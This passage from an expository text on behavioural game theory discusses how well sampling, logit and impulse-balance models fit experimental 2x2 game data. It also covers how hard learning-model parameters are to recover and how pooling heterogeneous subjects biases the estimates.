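and the solution is 6 per cent Up and 66 per cent Left. Samples of three would give 56 per cent Left, and samples of ten would give 71 per cent. Selten and Chmura first picked seven because of George Miller's 1956 paper on the limits of short-term memory, and later found that it fitted better than other sample sizes. For payoff-sampling the best size was six.

They ranked impulse balance first, followed by payoff-sampling, action-sampling, quantal response and Nash, with no significant difference between the top two. However, their calculations contained errors, including one in the first game. When the column player chooses Left exactly 10/11 of the time, the row player is indifferent, so the logit response is 0.5 for any λ, but the article gives 0.29. Rounding 10/11 to 0.9 produces this figure at their fitted λ of 8.84.

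After correcting the errors, Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, found that Nash clearly fitted worst and that the other four fitted about equally well. They also argued that impulse balance had succeeded in other experiments because of its built-in loss aversion, since the three other alternatives to Nash fitted better than it did once they included loss aversion too. In a reply, Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) acknowledged the corrections but maintained that the two sampling equilibria had an advantage.

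After the dispute, the evidence against Nash remains strong, but the evidence about the source of the noise is weak. Sampling and logit shocks perform almost equally well, which is unsurprising because their response curves are so similar. The sample size of seven is provisional because it comes from the analysis before the corrections. All five predictions concern average play, so they contain no information about β. The choice data are public, as *Replication data for: Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, so anyone can apply the round-by-round likelihood to them.

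### Do costly mistakes happen less often?

The sampling process assumes that trembles are equally likely however much payoff the player loses by them. Michael Mäs and Heinrich Nax tested this kind of assumption in 2016 using a laboratory coordination game on networks. About 96 per cent of decisions were best responses to the current situation. Subjects deviated less often when they would lose more money by it, and some deviated more than others. Wooyoung Lim and Philip Neary published an experiment the same year in which large groups played a coordination game and members preferred different actions. Most choices were again best responses, and the rate of mistakes varied with payoffs.

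With two actions, a constant tremble of 0.08 would produce a 4 per cent deviation rate, but not this pattern. The pattern favours payoff shocks over uniform trembles, and therefore Williams's approach to equilibrium selection over simple counts of mistakes.

It is weaker evidence against small samples, because players who sample also make most of their mistakes when the two actions are nearly equal, and those mistakes usually lose the least payoff. The clearest test would be to raise all the stakes. In Cason and colleagues' unstable game, higher pay reduced the share of Dumb, which is a hint that some of the noise depends on payoffs.

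A modeller can combine the explanations by assuming that players apply a logit rule to the expected payoffs in their sample. The rule adds a parameter that is hard to separate from k unless the data include both extreme records and different stakes.

### Recovering known parameters

A good test of an estimation method is to simulate players with known parameters and see whether the method finds them. Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, did this for four ways of identifying learning rules, and all of them had trouble telling which rule had generated the data. Salmon's follow-up paper, *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, describes the usual tests as having little power to reject wrong models. It also reports an experiment suggesting that people change their learning rule as they play, which a model with fixed β, k and ε cannot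 represent. To look for the cause of the estimation problems, James and Reagle, in *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models*, simulated bidders who learn by experience-weighted attraction and measured how much each parameter changed the bidders' scores when the random draws stayed the same.

The parameters are hard to estimate from Matching Pennies partly because the record stays near one half. With β = 0.999, k = 20 and ε = 0.05, the row player's probability of heads is usually within 4 percentage points of one half. The model's log-likelihood then exceeds that of a coin toss by only about 0.003 per choice on average. It would take about 700 choices for the total difference to reach the usual threshold of 1.92, and far more to estimate the three parameters separately. Nyarko and Schotter's subjects made 60 choices each.

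Experimenters can get more informative records by having subjects play against a computer program. They could estimate β from a run of one action followed by a run of the other, ε from a long run of a single action, and the steepness of the response from a program that kept the record near 60 per cent. Subjects should not know the program's rule, since they might then respond to the rule instead of the record.

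### Pooling different people

Because individual estimates are noisy, researchers often fit one set of parameters to everyone. Nathaniel Wilcox showed in 2006 that when people's parameters differ, fitting a single set can severely bias the estimates towards reinforcement learning over belief learning.

Suppose half the players show heads 80 per cent of the time, the other half show heads 20 per cent of the time, and nobody learns. If a randomly chosen player shows heads, there is an 80 per cent chance that they belong to the first group, so they show heads again with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A model with identical players can fit this only by assuming that players tend to repeat their own actions. Reinforcement learning produces this tendency, but belief learning, where a player responds to the opponent's actions, does not.

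A pooled memory factor can also describe almost every subject poorly. Among Nyarko and Schotter's 28 subjects, only one had an individual estimate within 0.15 of the pooled 0.61. Some of the spread in individual estimates is noise from short histories, so subjects probably differ less than their estimates do. Wilcox instead estimated how the parameters are distributed across people, and found that this greatly reduced the bias even when the assumed distribution was wrong.

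Ho, Wang and Camerer, in *Individual Differences in EWA Learning with Partial Payoff Information*, estimated the experience-weighted attraction model separately for each player. The estimates formed two clusters, neither of which matched traditional reinforcement or belief learning. A single bell curve for each parameter across players would miss these clusters.

### Good fit and poor forecasts

The likelihood only tests one-step predictions, because each round's prediction starts from what players actually did before it. To forecast a new session, the model has to rely on its own simulated history of play, so its errors affect later choices.

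In the example with two groups, the pooled rule of repeating the last action with probability 0.68 fits individual choices clearly better than a coin toss. But if simulated players follow it for 100 rounds, nearly all play heads between 35 and 65 per cent of the time, whereas in the real population half would play heads about 80 per cent of the time and half about 20 per cent.

Models that fit the estimation data best can also predict new data worse, because they fit noise. In *Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning* (1997), an earlier version of their paper, Camerer and Ho report that reinforcement models often fit the estimation data better than belief models but predicted the remaining data worse.

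In *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, Nyarko and Schotter report that their stated-belief model predicted choices, and changes in choices between rounds, far better than reinforcement learning or experience-weighted attraction. But the model needs each player to report their beliefs before every round, so forecasting a future session also requires a model of how people form those beliefs. A discounted record of past play was a poor model of this for these subjects.

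A stricter procedure is to estimate the parameters on some sessions, simulate complete sessions of other games from the first round, and compare the average play, the size of the swings and the spread across players with those observed. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's predictions of cooperation in new sessions came close to this standard. For the recency-weighted sampling process, the simulations should include short memories. With β at 0.61, the record has a half-life of 1.4 rounds and about four effective observations, so Aurell and Karreskog's results for β near 1 would be of little use for predicting how such players behave.
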